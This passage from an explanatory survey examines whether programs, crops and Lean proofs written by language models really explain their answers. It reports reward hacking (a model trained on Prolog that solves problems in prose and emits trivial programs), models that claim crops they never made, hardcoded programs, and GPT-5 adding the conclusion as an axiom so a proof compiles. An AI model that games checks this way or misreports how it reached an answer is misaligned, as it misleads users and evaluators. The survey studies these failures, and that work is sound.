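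Rough automatic labels for the modules that find numbers and dates nearly halved the error, including that of modules without such labels. Apart from the box labels, this is the only change in either table that improved the modules without reducing accuracy relative to the version it started from. Without the sorting modules, `find[touchdown]` has to pick the longest touchdown when it should return all of them. Subramanian and colleagues describe the resulting error of 8.4 as a deterioration, which makes sense only in comparison with the 6.5 achieved with the extra labels, so this version presumably had those labels too.

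On DROP, modules that did their named jobs coped better with new combinations. A network trained on questions about maximums and tested on minimums scored 32.3 without the module labels and 78.3 with them. On NLVR2, however, the least faithful network tended to generalize best in three such tests, so accuracy on unfamiliar programs can't replace a direct check of the modules. *Neuro-Symbolic VQA* (2021), a review, describes a network that drew outlines around objects. Most of its modules behaved as intended, but one had instead become a preprocessing step for the others.

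### Programs that give the right answer by accident

A program may answer a different question from the one posed, even when every operation does exactly what its name describes, as in Python. Such a program is *spurious* if it still returns the right answer. *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations* (Pasupat and Liang, 2016) illustrates this with a table of an athlete's races, with columns for year, venue, position, event and time. The question is "Where did the last 1st place finish occur?", and the answer is Thailand.

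One program selects the rows with first-place finishes and returns the venue of the last one. Another selects the same rows and returns the venue of the one with the longest time. Both return Thailand because the athlete's last win was in a relay, which took longer than the earlier 400-metre win. To distinguish the programs, Pasupat and Liang shuffle the entries within each column and run both again.

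| Table | Rows with a first place | Last one | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Finland 2003, 46.69; Thailand 2007, 182.05 | Thailand | Thailand |
| Changed | Germany 2003, 180.32; China 2005, 47.12 | China | Germany |

A person who reads the question and the changed table will answer "China", which rules out the second program. A third program takes 2008, the year in the last row of the original table, subtracts 1, and returns the venue for 2007. It also gives Thailand, although it has nothing to do with winning.

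Pasupat and Liang searched for every program up to a fixed size that gave the right answer. Over 14,152 questions about Wikipedia tables, they found an average of about 25,000 programs per question. These fell into 1,237 groups whose members gave the same answers on 30 altered tables. On 252 questions for which they had written a correct program, the group containing that program averaged about 3,000 programs. If the two averages are comparable, roughly seven out of eight programs with the right answer were spurious, so a single correct answer reveals little about the program that produced it. A trained system learns to prefer some programs over others, so it may pick spurious ones at a different rate.

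People can't answer every question on 30 tables, so the method selects the five that should separate the groups best. If $\mathcal{Q}$ is the set of groups and $F_t$ contains those that give the answers $t$ on the selected tables, the expected remaining uncertainty is

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{Q}|}\sum_t |F_t|\log_2|F_t|$$

Suppose three groups remain and return China, Germany and China on one new table. The first and third still agree, which leaves $\tfrac{2}{3}$ of a bit of uncertainty. If they return Finland, China and China on a second table, the two tables together distinguish all three groups, leaving no uncertainty.

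With perfect answers on five tables, this method ruled out 98.3 percent of the spurious programs. With answers from crowd workers, it ruled out 92.1 percent on the questions where a correct program survived. However, mistakes and ambiguous questions eliminated every program for 11.3 percent of the questions, and they eliminated the correct group for another 9 percent. When Pasupat and Liang allowed each program one disagreement, they lost all the programs for only 3 percent of the questions but removed only 78 percent of the spurious ones.

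Programs that reach the right answer by chance are a bigger problem with yes-or-no questions, because even a program unrelated to the question is right about half the time. *Weakly-supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples* (2017) uses a dataset that pairs every sentence with four images, so a program with a 50% chance of being right on each image passes all four only once in 16 times. *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering* (2023) describes a method that needs no extra answers. It discards programs whose results differ greatly from those of the other candidates, which works only if the correct programs aren't the outliers.

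Tests of current systems that write SQL, the standard language for database queries, have much the same weakness. The usual test runs the generated query and a human-written reference query on one database and compares the results. *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a program to search for a small database on which the two queries return different results. For example, queries for "all numbers above 1" and "all numbers above 2" return the same result on a table containing only 5, but different results on a table containing only 2. On BIRD, a widely used benchmark, this stricter test lowered the measured accuracy of ten methods by 11.3 to 14.2 percent and changed their ranking considerably.

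The methods lost many points because the reference query was wrong. One question asked for the youngest patient with an abnormal protein level. The reference query should have excluded two codes for normal results, but an error in its condition made it exclude only one. All ten methods produced queries that differed from it. Another question could mean either the number of patients or the number of examinations. The search can prove that two programs differ, but Klopfenstein and colleagues still had to read the question to decide which program matched it.

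### Visual programs written by language models

Since 2023, language models not trained for the task have been able to write programs that process images. *Visual Programming* (2023) introduced VisProg, in which each line of the program calls an existing vision model, an image-processing routine or a Python function. The paper presents the program as an interpretable rationale for the answer. In ViperGPT, according to *Don't Show Pixels, Show Cues* (2026), the language model receives a list of functions for vision tasks and writes Python code that calls them.

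These programs can help locate errors. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) uses the example "Is there either a laptop or a chair that is made of plastic?" VisProg locates both objects, crops them from the image and queries a vision model about each. For the laptop, the model scores "no" at 0.69 and "yes" at 0.30, and the final answer is wrongly "no". The intermediate results show which step failed. The researchers inspected 100 examples from each of three datasets and found that few programs were wrong and that most errors came from the vision models. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026) similarly traced wrong answers from ViperGPT to digits that its detector had missed. But the choice of language model also mattered, and an incorrect program reduced accuracy on one addition task to almost zero.

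Both studies looked for the causes of wrong answers. In *Visual Unit Tests for More Robust Visual Programming*, Panagopoulou, Zhou and colleagues (2024) measured how often right answers come from wrong programs. Two experienced programmers graded 100 programs that had answered correctly and judged 77 percent fully correct, which leaves 23 percent with some fault. The paper's abstract puts the share of incorrect programs at 33 percent. The 23 percent figure fits better with the paper's claim of a 40 percent reduction, since the new method raised the fully correct share to 86 percent and so cut the faulty share from 23 to 14 percent.

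That method applies the idea of the changed table to images. A language model writes descriptions of new images, along with the answer the question should have for each, and an image generator draws them. The system runs five candidate programs on five of these images and keeps the program with the most right answers. Accuracy rose by an average of 11.4 points across three datasets for two small language models, although annotators found only 75 percent of the tests correct. Wrong logic had been the most common fault before, but many of the faults that remained in the selected programs were missing checks, such as not checking for an empty list that would crash the code.

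Some versions of the system also fall back on an ordinary vision-language model to answer the question when a program crashes. With CodeLlama 7B writing the programs, this fallback raised average accuracy from 35.1 to 48.6 percent, so more than a quarter of the right answers depended on it. Showing users the crashed program as the explanation for those answers would be misleading. A similar but less visible problem arises when the program passes the whole question to a vision model in one line. The answer then depends on the program, but the program explains no more than `extract-answer` does.

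Newer evaluations examine the steps as well as the answer, though some of their labels are broader than what they test. *Benchmarking Multimodal CoT Reward Model Stepwise by Visual Program* (2025) runs visual programs and uses the intermediate values to grade each block of code for relevance, logic and attributes. The attribute grade measures whether a vision function recognized an object correctly, which is close to what Subramanian and colleagues measured. But a block counts as relevant if it compiles and runs, so code that searches for cats could be graded relevant to a question about dogs. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey, finds this to be a general problem and calls for measures that distinguish operations that only run from those that reveal evidence for the answer.

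### Crops that miss the object

Many recent models write the program one step at a time. Given a photograph, they write code that crops and enlarges part of it, receive the crop, and continue until they answer. The sequence of crops seems to show where the model looked.

*CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the crops that models make while answering show what the question asks about. It used V\*, a set of questions about small objects in large photographs. GPT-4o judged whether anything mentioned in the question was clearly visible in each crop, and an answer passed if at least one crop met that test. Only 57 percent of DeepEyes's correct answers passed, and 43 percent of Pixel-Reasoner's. A third model, Thyme, called its tools in fewer than 10 percent of cases and often wrote about a "cropped image" without having made one, so the execution guarantee did not apply.

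Hou and colleagues blame training that rewards correct answers, or any tool use, regardless of what the tool returns. They trained their model, CodeV, with an extra reward whenever a judge found useful evidence in a crop. The table gives the share of all questions each model answered correctly, and the share it answered correctly with at least one good crop. HRBench-8K uses much larger photographs.

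| Model | V\*: correct | V\*: correct with a good crop | HRBench-8K: correct | HRBench-8K: correct with a good crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 84.8% | 49.7% | 69.1% | 6.7% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 79.6% | 34.1% | 68.5% | 7.6% |
| Thyme | 82.7% | 7.0% | 71.2% | 1.2% |
| CodeV | 84.8% | 68.0% | 71.3% | 13.3% |

CodeV produces the best crops without losing accuracy, but the evaluation uses nearly the same criterion as the judge that determined its rewards during training. On the largest photographs, more than four fifths of its correct answers still lack a good crop.

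A good crop may also go unused, so Hou and colleagues replaced all the returned crops on V\* with blank images, noise or random other parts of the photograph, or removed them. DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner changed their answers in 1 to 6 percent of cases. CodeV changed its written reasoning in 79 to 90 percent of cases but its answer in only 8 to 10 percent. Hou and colleagues conclude that CodeV relies on its tools. Its reasoning clearly does, but for most questions the answer would have been the same without them. The model still had the original photograph and often switched to another way of answering when the crop was useless. The crop may still have determined the answer in the normal run, but this test can't show whether it did.

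*The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) separates three routes to a model's answer: directly from the image and question, through the picture the tool returns, and through the act of calling the tool, regardless of what it returns. The paper's test isolates the second route by changing only the returned picture. On many runs, the answer did not depend on that picture, even though models with tools scored better overall.

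The third route may explain that improvement. Writing a tool call makes a model state in words what it is looking for and where, which could help even if it never sees the crop. *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* (2026) tested this by training a model whose tool calls returned only a note that the image had been skipped. That model did at least as well as one that received the crops. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which replacing the returned images with noise lowered performance by 0.52 percent, while corrupting the accompanying text lowered it by 13.09 percent.

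*Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) reviews this research and reports that most of the gains from training models to use visual tools come from the models' own abilities, not from the images the tools return. Yet it also recommends visible zooming because it "shows which region an answer is based on", although on the evidence from these models, zooming shows only which region the program cropped.

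## Language models that write programs for a solver

Visual programs call neural networks while they run, because ordinary code can't identify what is in a photograph. A word problem or a timetable is already words and numbers, so a language model can translate all of it into a formal language, a step called *formalization*. An interpreter or a *solver* then works out the answer. A solver is a program that searches for values that satisfy a formal statement, or for a proof of it.

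### From word problem to program

In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) had a language model answer school mathematics questions by writing Python. In one question, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. The program sets `tennis_balls = 5` and `bought_balls = 2 * 3`, then adds the two, and the interpreter returns 11. With Codex, an early code-writing model, this method solved 72.0 percent of GSM8K, a standard set of such questions, compared with 65.6 percent when Codex reasoned in prose. On a version with numbers of up to seven digits, the programs solved 61.2 percent and prose reasoning solved 23.1 percent. In 16 of 25 cases that Gao and colleagues inspected, the prose steps were nearly the same for small and large numbers, so the errors were in the arithmetic rather than the plan.

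Other systems from the same period divide the work in the same way. Faithful CoT (Qing Lyu and colleagues, 2023) leaves the computation to an interpreter, Logic-LM sends logical formulas to a solver, and LINC (2023) combines a language model with a theorem prover for first-order logic. LINC's mistakes differed greatly in type and frequency from those of chain-of-thought prompting. This is modest evidence that the prover affected the answers, since a system that only repackaged the model's answers should make much the same mistakes as the model.

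The case for these systems is again the "by construction" argument that the program must be the reason for the answer because it produces the answer. Wang, Seggoju and Paschke still credit solver pipelines with "faithfulness, verifiability, and auditability".

In one of PAL's own examples, the language model does part of the reasoning before the program runs. The question mixes furniture and fridges with two potatoes, two onions, and one each of cauliflower, lettuce and cabbage, and asks for the number of vegetables. The program lists the vegetables with their quantities and adds these up to get 7. The code doesn't separate the vegetables from the other items, because Gao and colleagues expect the language model to do this while writing the list. This is harmless here because anyone can check the list, but nothing in the design prevents a model from doing more or all of the work before the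 program runs.

### Search logs as the trace

A program lists the facts and rules that a solver can use, but it doesn't show which ones the solver used. In *Neuro-Symbolic Integration Brings Causal and Reliable Reasoning Proofs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) present CaRing, a system that keeps this record. A language model translates the problem into Prolog, a language in which a program is a set of facts and rules and an interpreter searches for a way to derive the answer from them. CaRing runs the program on a modified interpreter that records each rule it applies during the search.

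In their example, the facts are that Beth is Morty's mother and Rick is Beth's father. The rules are that mothers and fathers are parents, and that a parent's parent is a grandparent. Asked for Morty's grandparent, the interpreter returns Rick with a record of the derivation:

1. Beth is Morty's mother, so she is his parent.
2. Rick is Beth's father, so he is her parent.
3. Rick is therefore Morty's grandparent.

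The run that finds the answer also produces this derivation, which is an advantage over *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning*, where a separate procedure constructs the derivation afterwards. But the derivation still isn't a full record of the search. Prolog first looks for Beth's mother, finds none and moves on to her father. The derivation leaves out the failed attempt, though few users would want to see it.

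Yang and colleagues compared these derivations with reference proofs. They represented each proof as a network of statements and inferences, and scored its similarity to the reference as

$$1-\frac{\delta}{\max(n_p,\,n_r)}$$

where $\delta$ is the number of changes needed to turn one network into the other, and $n_p$ and $n_r$ are the sizes of the generated and reference proofs. The table gives results for the largest model they used, Code-LLaMA with 34 billion parameters. ProofWriter consists of logic puzzles.

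| Questions | Method | Correct answers | Proof similarity when the answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | Prose reasoning | 52.0% | 27.7% |
| ProofWriter | Prolog | 96.5% | 86.1% |
| GSM8K | Prose reasoning | 35.2% | 37.1% |
| GSM8K | Prolog | 42.2% | 54.3% |

The similarity score is a poor measure of causal faithfulness. For every correct GSM8K answer, the Prolog derivation produced the answer, yet on average these derivations get only about half the maximum similarity score against the reference. A problem can have more than one good solution, and the reference contains only one.

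Yang and colleagues call their proofs "causal and reliable" provided that the language model translates the problem correctly, the same condition as in *Logic-LM*. But a translation can also contain the answer. If the language model had worked out Morty's grandparent itself and written "Rick is Morty's grandparent" into the program as a fact, the derivation would consist of that one line. It would accurately record what Prolog did without explaining how the language model got the answer.

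### Prolog as a wrapper for an answer in prose

Training can push a model in this direction. In *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*, Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on GSM8K. The model wrote reasoning in prose and then a Prolog program. The basic reward was for correct answers, format and syntax. A program counted as structured if it defined at least one relation besides the one that returns the answer and contained at least one arithmetic constraint.

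The most accurate version answered 89.9 percent of the questions correctly, but only 1.6 percent of its programs were structured. It worked through the problem in prose and left only the final calculation to Prolog. Mellgren and colleagues call this reward hacking, because the model earned the reward for a correct answer without doing the symbolic reasoning the reward was meant to encourage.

They then added rewards for structure and for similarity to a reference program. A program that simply stated a number as its answer kept only a fifth of the structure reward. The table compares the two rewards under three sets of instructions, with up to 20 attempts per question.

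| Instructions | Reward | Correct answers | Structured programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number the reasoning steps | Basic | 89.9% | 1.6% |
| Number the reasoning steps | With structure | 83.7% | 89.6% |
| Review the reasoning before writing code | Basic | 88.5% | 1.3% |
| Review the reasoning before writing code | With structure | 87.7% | 91.5% |
| Write every number as a named fact | Basic | 66.9% | 94.7% |
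| Write every number as a named fact | With structure | 62.4% | 90.4% |

Mellgren and colleagues conclude that accuracy trades off against auditability, but judging by their figures, the trade-off can be very small. When the model reviewed its reasoning first, the structure reward raised the share of structured programs from 1.3 to 91.5 percent, with three fewer correct answers out of 375. The large losses in accuracy occurred when the model was instructed to name every number.

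The check for structure covers only the code, though. A model could solve the problem in prose and then write a well-structured program that produces the same number, and that program would pass.

### Solving the problem before writing the program

Finding out how often this happens requires reading what the model writes before the program. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) did so on a large scale in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*. They call a passage *solver-like* if it assigns, tests or rules out values for the problem's unknowns, which is the solver's job. Restating the problem, choosing how to encode it and planning the code do not count.

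In their example, a seating puzzle, Ann, Bob and Cy sit in chairs 1 to 3, Ann is to the left of Bob, and Cy is not in chair 1. The sentence "I need a variable for each person's chair" is about the encoding. "Cy can't be in chair 1 and neither can Bob, so Ann is" is solver-like. If "left of" doesn't require "next to", two orders satisfy the conditions: Ann, Bob, Cy and Ann, Cy, Bob.

Suppose the model reaches the answer Ann, Cy, Bob in its reasoning and then writes a program. Amonkar and colleagues distinguish four kinds of program by how much of that answer the program reuses. The last column gives the number of each kind they found among the 1,791 programs that ran.

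| Kind | What the program might do in the seating puzzle | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded | Prints "Ann, Cy, Bob" | 47 |
| Partly fixed | Puts Ann in chair 1 and searches for places for the other two | 88 |
| Steered | Checks orders against both conditions, but tries "Ann, Cy, Bob" first so that the search stops there | 28 |
| Independent | Checks orders against both conditions, without favouring the earlier answer | 1,628 |

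All four programs produce the answer when they run, so all four are faithful by the usual argument. The hardcoded program is faithful only in the sense that it prints the answer written into it. The reasons for the seating order are in the prose, which no solver guarantees.

### How the study labelled 2,000 programs

The problems came from four collections, 100 from each. The task is to find a time when everyone is free in Calendar Scheduling, a route across a city that meets as many friends as possible in Meeting Planning, the solution to a logic grid puzzle in ZebraLogic, and a plan for restacking blocks in BlocksWorld. The models wrote each program either in Python, where they had to design the search themselves, or in a language where they only had to state the conditions. For the second option, they used PDDL, a planning language, for BlocksWorld and the input language of Z3, a general-purpose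 solver, for the other three collections.

GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B wrote programs for every collection in both languages. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote programs for each collection in only one language, because the model behind its online service changed during the study. This produced 2,000 programs, each with the full reasoning that preceded it. The study excluded Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini because their providers release at most a summary of the reasoning. The Python and Z3 prompts included an explicit instruction to let the program solve the problem instead of solving it in prose.

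Another language model, Gemma 4 31B, did the labelling. It marked which paragraphs of the reasoning were solver-like, extracted any complete answer from those paragraphs, and then compared the program with the reasoning. Scripts checked whether the extracted answer was correct and whether it matched the program's output.

A human annotator who had not seen Gemma's labels agreed with them on 103 of 110 paragraphs. The checks on the labels for the kind of program are weaker. A human agreed with 38 of 40 but had read Gemma's evidence for them first. A second language model, working blind, agreed with 19 of 20, but the labelling prompt included examples drawn from those 20, so the 19 of 20 figure is probably too high. Gemma labelled the reasoning and the programs separately, and the two sets of labels were mostly consistent. Only 6 of the 163 programs it marked as inheriting an answer came after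 reasoning with no solver-like passages.

### Redundant work and inherited answers

The models did part of the solver's job in 85 percent of cases, and solver-like passages made up 24 percent of all reasoning tokens (words or parts of words). In 77 percent of cases, these passages contained a complete answer. In Meeting Planning, the amount of solver-like reasoning increased with problem size, from 3,873 tokens for the smallest third of the problems to 10,971 for the largest third, although a solver should save the most effort on large problems.

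Most of this work was redundant. Only 9 percent of the programs that ran carried over anything from the earlier answer. GPT-OSS wrote 40 of the 47 hardcoded programs, all in Python for Meeting Planning. In one of these, the model reasoned that someone starting at Nob Hill should leave at 10:58, reach the Presidio at 11:15 and meet Robert until 1:15. The program only prints a list of sentences with these times.

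In Meeting Planning, the solver-like share of the reasoning was 20 percentage points higher when the model wrote Python than when it wrote Z3. A Z3 program can leave the order of the visits to the solver, but a Python program has to search through the orders, and the model apparently often worked out a good order itself instead. BlocksWorld shows a similar gap between Python and PDDL, but the PDDL prompt also supplied a file describing the start and goal, which may explain some of the gap.

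Amonkar and colleagues found no sign that more solving in the reasoning made programs more or less accurate. They compared runs on the same problem and adjusted for the model and language. A 10-percentage-point increase in solver-like text was associated with a 0.7-point increase in accuracy, with an uncertainty range from −1.1 to 2.2.

### When the earlier answer is wrong

When an independent program prints the same answer as the reasoning before it, the program may have computed that answer or copied it in a way nobody noticed. The two answers matched exactly in 88 percent of the cases that could be compared, as one would expect if both were usually right. Cases where the reasoning reached a wrong answer are more useful for telling these two possibilities apart.

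| Kind of program | Correct when the earlier answer was wrong | Correct when the earlier answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded | 0 of 19 | 26 of 26 |
| Partly fixed | 1 of 13 | At least 93% |
| Steered | 2 of 2 | At least 93% |
| Independent | 32% of 84 | At least 93% |

In the right-hand column, where the earlier answer is right, every kind of program nearly always prints a correct answer. The usual evaluation checks outputs, so it can't distinguish a program that searches for the answer from one that only prints it.

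In the left-hand column, the result for hardcoded programs is true almost by definition, since a program that prints a wrong answer is wrong, so it mainly confirms that the labels make sense. The independent programs are better evidence. About 27 of the 84 gave a correct answer after wrong reasoning, so their output can't have been a copy of the earlier answer. A few of these recoveries may not be real, because the extraction of earlier answers sometimes merged two tentative Meeting Planning routes into one faulty route.

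But 37 of the 84 independent programs printed the same wrong answer as the reasoning. A shared misreading could explain this. If the model takes "left of" to mean "right of", its reasoning and its program will contain the same error without either copying the other. Gemma may instead have failed to detect subtler kinds of inheritance, a possibility Amonkar and colleagues also mention.

An example in their paper makes the second possibility plausible. The task was to find half an hour for Emily, Melissa and Frank, where Frank "does not want to meet on Monday after 9:30". The model's reasoning treated it as unclear whether the meeting had to start or end by 9:30. The model worked out that only 9:00 to 9:30 was possible, then cited that solution when it chose to require an end by 9:30 "to be safe". Gemma labelled the program independent because the program searches under all the conditions.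 Yet the earlier answer seems to have influenced one of those conditions. This didn't change the result here, since Melissa is busy from 9:30 and both readings lead to the same slot, but on another problem it could.

This comparison also only sorts existing runs by whether the reasoning was right, and problems the model reasons about incorrectly are likely to be harder to program too. A direct test would be to replace the answer in the reasoning with a different one, have the model write the program again, and check whether the output changes to match.

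### Warnings, batches and hidden values

Amonkar and colleagues intervened on the prompt in three ways. They added one of two warnings against solving the problem in prose, each with a worked example about wages. They put five problems into one prompt and asked for five programs. They also replaced each value in the problem with a placeholder.

In a calendar problem with placeholders, the task is to schedule a meeting of length D1 for Person1 and Person2 between T3 and T5 on Day1. Person2 is busy from T3 to T2 and from T4 to T6. The numbering is random, so T1 need not be earlier than T2. The model writes a program using these placeholders, and the program receives the real names, times and durations only when it runs.

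| Change to the prompt | Solver-like tokens per problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Warning against working out the answer first | −23% | +1 point |
| Warning against calculating with the given values | −15% | No change |
| Five problems at once | −62% | −5.9 points |
| Hidden values | −97% | +2.6 points |

The rows cover different sets of problems, but on the problems used for hidden values the warnings still removed only 32 and 18 percent of the solver-like tokens. They reduced the solver-like share of the reasoning by about a quarter. The warnings were better at removing the obvious cases. With one warning, GPT-OSS's hardcoded Meeting Planning programs fell from 40 to 0, but its partly fixed programs rose from 11 to 15. With the other, the counts fell to 1 and 7. Some programs now calculated the times but still used an order of visits that the model had chosen in prose. A user who inspected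 only the code would find these harder to spot than a printed list.

Putting several problems into one prompt shortened all the reasoning by about the same proportion, so it didn't specifically discourage solving.

Hiding the values reduced solver-like text from 2,820 tokens per problem to 78. Accuracy rose, but within the margin of error, so the safe conclusion is that it did not suffer. The largest gain was for GPT-OSS on Meeting Planning in Python, from 66 to 82 percent. GPT-OSS solved 28 problems there only when the values were hidden, and for 13 of them, the program it wrote when the values were visible had inherited its answer. But Qwen's reasoning became 54 percent longer on average, apparently because more of it went into making the program handle the hidden values.

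### Why hidden values make a good faithfulness test

A warning asks the model not to use a bypass, while hidden values remove one. Write $\pi$ for the finished program and $v$ for the values. The model has to complete $\pi$ before anyone supplies $v$, and the answer is

$$y=\pi(v)$$

so the values can affect the answer only through the program. When the model can see the values, they can also affect the answer through the reasoning, which may shape $\pi$ to suit them. The biased bank could close a similar gap by making its network write the decline rules before it received any applicant's file.

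The method also avoids the difficult step of judging whether a program copied something. If accuracy collapses when the values are hidden, the system probably depended on answers it had worked out beforehand, but if accuracy holds up, its programs can compute the answers themselves. An experimenter could also run the same finished program on many sets of values, much as Pasupat and Liang ran programs on altered tables. A program that prints the right meeting time for 30 different calendars is very unlikely to have been built around one of them.

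The result applies to programs the model wrote without access to the values. It doesn't show that a program the same model wrote with access to them was independent of them. Independence is guaranteed for a particular answer only if the values are hidden from the model in the run that produces that answer.

Hiding values also works only if they can be separated from the structure of the problem. Replacing Ann, Bob and Cy with Person1, Person2 and Person3 in the seating puzzle leaves it just as easy to solve in prose, because its difficulty lies in the conditions. Amonkar and colleagues therefore used placeholders only for Calendar Scheduling and Meeting Planning, with two of the three models. Even in these tasks, the model can write a fixed order of placeholders into the program, though it can seldom determine whether that order works without the times.

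Hiding the values also does not ensure that the program represents the problem correctly. If the model mistranslates "Person2 is busy from T4 to T6" as "Person2 is free from T4 to T6", the program will calculate a wrong meeting time from the real values, and the answer will depend on every line of the faulty program.

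## Lean proofs written by language models

A wrong translation is harder to notice when the system returns a mathematical proof. Lean is a language for writing mathematics, and a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof written in it. Language models can now write Lean proofs for arguments in ordinary English as well as for theorems, so a system can present a checked proof as the trace of its answer.

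Lean's kernel guarantees that a proof it accepts is valid, but it can't determine whether the formal text means what the English text meant. Researchers in this area call a formalization "faithful" if it preserves the original meaning. This is a different sense of the word from the one used for reasoning traces that show what caused an output.

### What Lean checks and what it takes on trust

Suppose the premises are "Rex is a dog" and "All dogs bark", and the conclusion is "Rex barks". A language model might write this file:

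```
axiom Animal : Type
axiom Rex : Animal
axiom Dog : Animal → Prop
axiom Barks : Animal → Prop
axiom h1 : Dog Rex
axiom h2 : ∀ x, Dog x → Barks x
theorem goal : Barks Rex := h2 Rex h1
```

The word `axiom` introduces something without proof. The first four lines set up the vocabulary, `h1` and `h2` state the premises, and the last line proves the conclusion by applying the rule about dogs to Rex. Lean also accepts a shorter file:

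```
axiom RexBarks : Prop
axiom h : RexBarks
theorem goal : RexBarks := h
```

This proof introduces the sentence "Rex barks", assumes it, and proves it by citing the assumption. It is as valid as the longer proof but contains neither premise. It even passes the first loan test, since deleting `h` breaks the proof.

Lean accepts any statement as an axiom, even a false one. The *Axioms* chapter of the Lean Language Reference includes an example that derives 2 = 5 from a false axiom. Another chapter, *Validating a Lean Proof*, separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means, and leaves the second question to people. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on. In ordinary mathematics the list should contain only three standard axioms, so an extra one is easy to notice. But in a word problem the premises are also axioms, so someone has to compare each entry with the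 English text of the problem.

### Looking for formalization gaming

In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested whether language models exploit this gap. They define *formalization gaming* as a translation error that lets a proof compile when a faithful translation would not have. The definition depends only on the outcome, so it covers both deliberate tricks and lucky mistakes.

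GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 each worked on 303 short logic problems, 203 from FOLIO and 100 from Multi-LogiEval. For each problem, the model had to say whether the conclusion was true, false or uncertain given the premises. In the one-pass version, it wrote the axioms, theorem and proof together, under three conditions.

| Condition | What the model had to do | Worked examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
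| Baseline | Decide the answer freely | Three, one of them without a possible proof |
| Directed | Prove "true" in one run and "false" in another, or report failure | Two, one of them a failure |
| Nudged | The same, with a hint that a literal translation may not be enough | One, a success |

Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming in one-pass work. Between 87 and 99 percent of the one-pass files compiled, and in the baseline condition 94 to 98 percent of the "true" and "false" answers were right. The models also mostly reported failure when they should have. When told to prove FOLIO conclusions true, GPT-5 reported failure on 66 percent of them, close to the share that are false or uncertain, which is about 65 percent. With the nudge, the rate of reported failure fell only to 62 percent.

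### Wrong answers from faithful translations

They then used another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, to examine 124 one-pass proofs that compiled but gave a wrong "true" or "false" answer. It classified the formalization as faithful in 95 of them (77 percent).

Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were not cheating, but a valid proof can't give a wrong answer if the axioms mean what the premises mean and the theorem means what the conclusion means. So each of the 95 cases must involve a wrong label, contradictory or ambiguous text, an answer that differs from what the model proved, or a translation error that the judge overlooked. Kim and colleagues found eight faulty problems in FOLIO. In four of them, two premises contradict each other about whether James is at work in the lab, and anything follows from a contradiction. But the paper doesn't sort the 95 cases by cause,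 so the figure may reflect the datasets and the judge more than the models.

Of the other 29 cases, 11 relied on common-sense facts missing from the premises, and only 2 assumed the conclusion. The nudge seems to have made unfaithful formalizations more common, with 17 of 49 unfaithful, compared with 12 of 75 in the other two conditions.

The directed and nudged runs also provide a test that doesn't depend on a judge. If a model proves a conclusion true in one run and false in another, either the premises contradict each other or at least one of the translations is wrong. On FOLIO, this happened on 7 to 11 problems per model and condition, and on at most 4 after Kim and colleagues removed the faulty problems. On Multi-LogiEval, it happened on 3 to 11, partly because some questions were ambiguous. The test can't catch a model that makes up an axiom to get a proof in one direction but fails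 to find a proof in the other.

### Axioms added in the second stage

In the two-stage version, the model first wrote the axioms and the theorem, with a placeholder for the proof. It then received this file and the English text again, with instructions to fill in the proof and change nothing else.

GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs. Kim and colleagues set aside two that involved faulty problems, and the judge sorted the rest.

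| What the added axiom did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Stated the conclusion itself | 59 |
| Stated a common-sense fact missing from the premises | 17 |
| Stated something invented | 13 |
| Contradicted the other axioms | 12 |
| Contained another error | 2 |
| Nothing wrong | 2 |

So in more than half of the cases, GPT-5 did what the three-line file does, seemingly as a last resort. Of the 88 problems affected, 73 had an added axiom in some runs but not in others. On these problems, runs with an added axiom took 2.06 attempts on average, compared with 1.31 for runs without one. But the first-stage translation also varied between runs, with "someone" becoming "there is a person" in one and "every person" in another, so some of the files may have had no valid proof for GPT-5 to find.

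The design of the second stage probably also encouraged the additions. A model that received a bad translation couldn't correct it. The prompt allowed the answer "uncertain", but its only worked example was a successful proof. The nudged condition also had no example of failure, and it produced more unfaithful formalizations than the other one-pass conditions.

Added axioms are easy to find by comparing the two files. The tool comparator, which the Lean Language Reference recommends for untrusted proofs, automates this check. It takes a trusted file of theorem statements and rejects any solution that alters them or uses an axiom outside a permitted list. If that list had been the first-stage axioms, comparator should have rejected all 107 files.

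DeepSeek-R1 changed the axioms in only two cases. Its errors usually came from mistranslating a premise in the first stage. In those cases, both files contain the same wrong axiom, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error, and comparator would accept the proof.

### Medals in Tokyo

One FOLIO problem, Case 177, shows both failures. A premise states that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals at the last summer Olympics. The dataset labels the conclusion "true". Deriving this answer requires a rule that whoever won the most medals in the host city won the most at the games held there. The premises don't state this rule, but people supply it without noticing.

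| | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Premise in Lean | The US won the most medals in a place, Tokyo | The US won the most medals at an event, the last Olympics |
| Conclusion in Lean | The US won the most medals at an event, the last Olympics | The same sentence as its premise |
| Change in the second stage | Adds the conclusion as an axiom | None |
| Final answer | Uncertain | True |

GPT-5 translated the premise correctly but couldn't prove the theorem. It then added the conclusion as an axiom, although adding the missing rule would have been a defensible repair. It answered "uncertain" and acknowledged that the axiom was illegitimate, so it was not presenting the proof as genuine.

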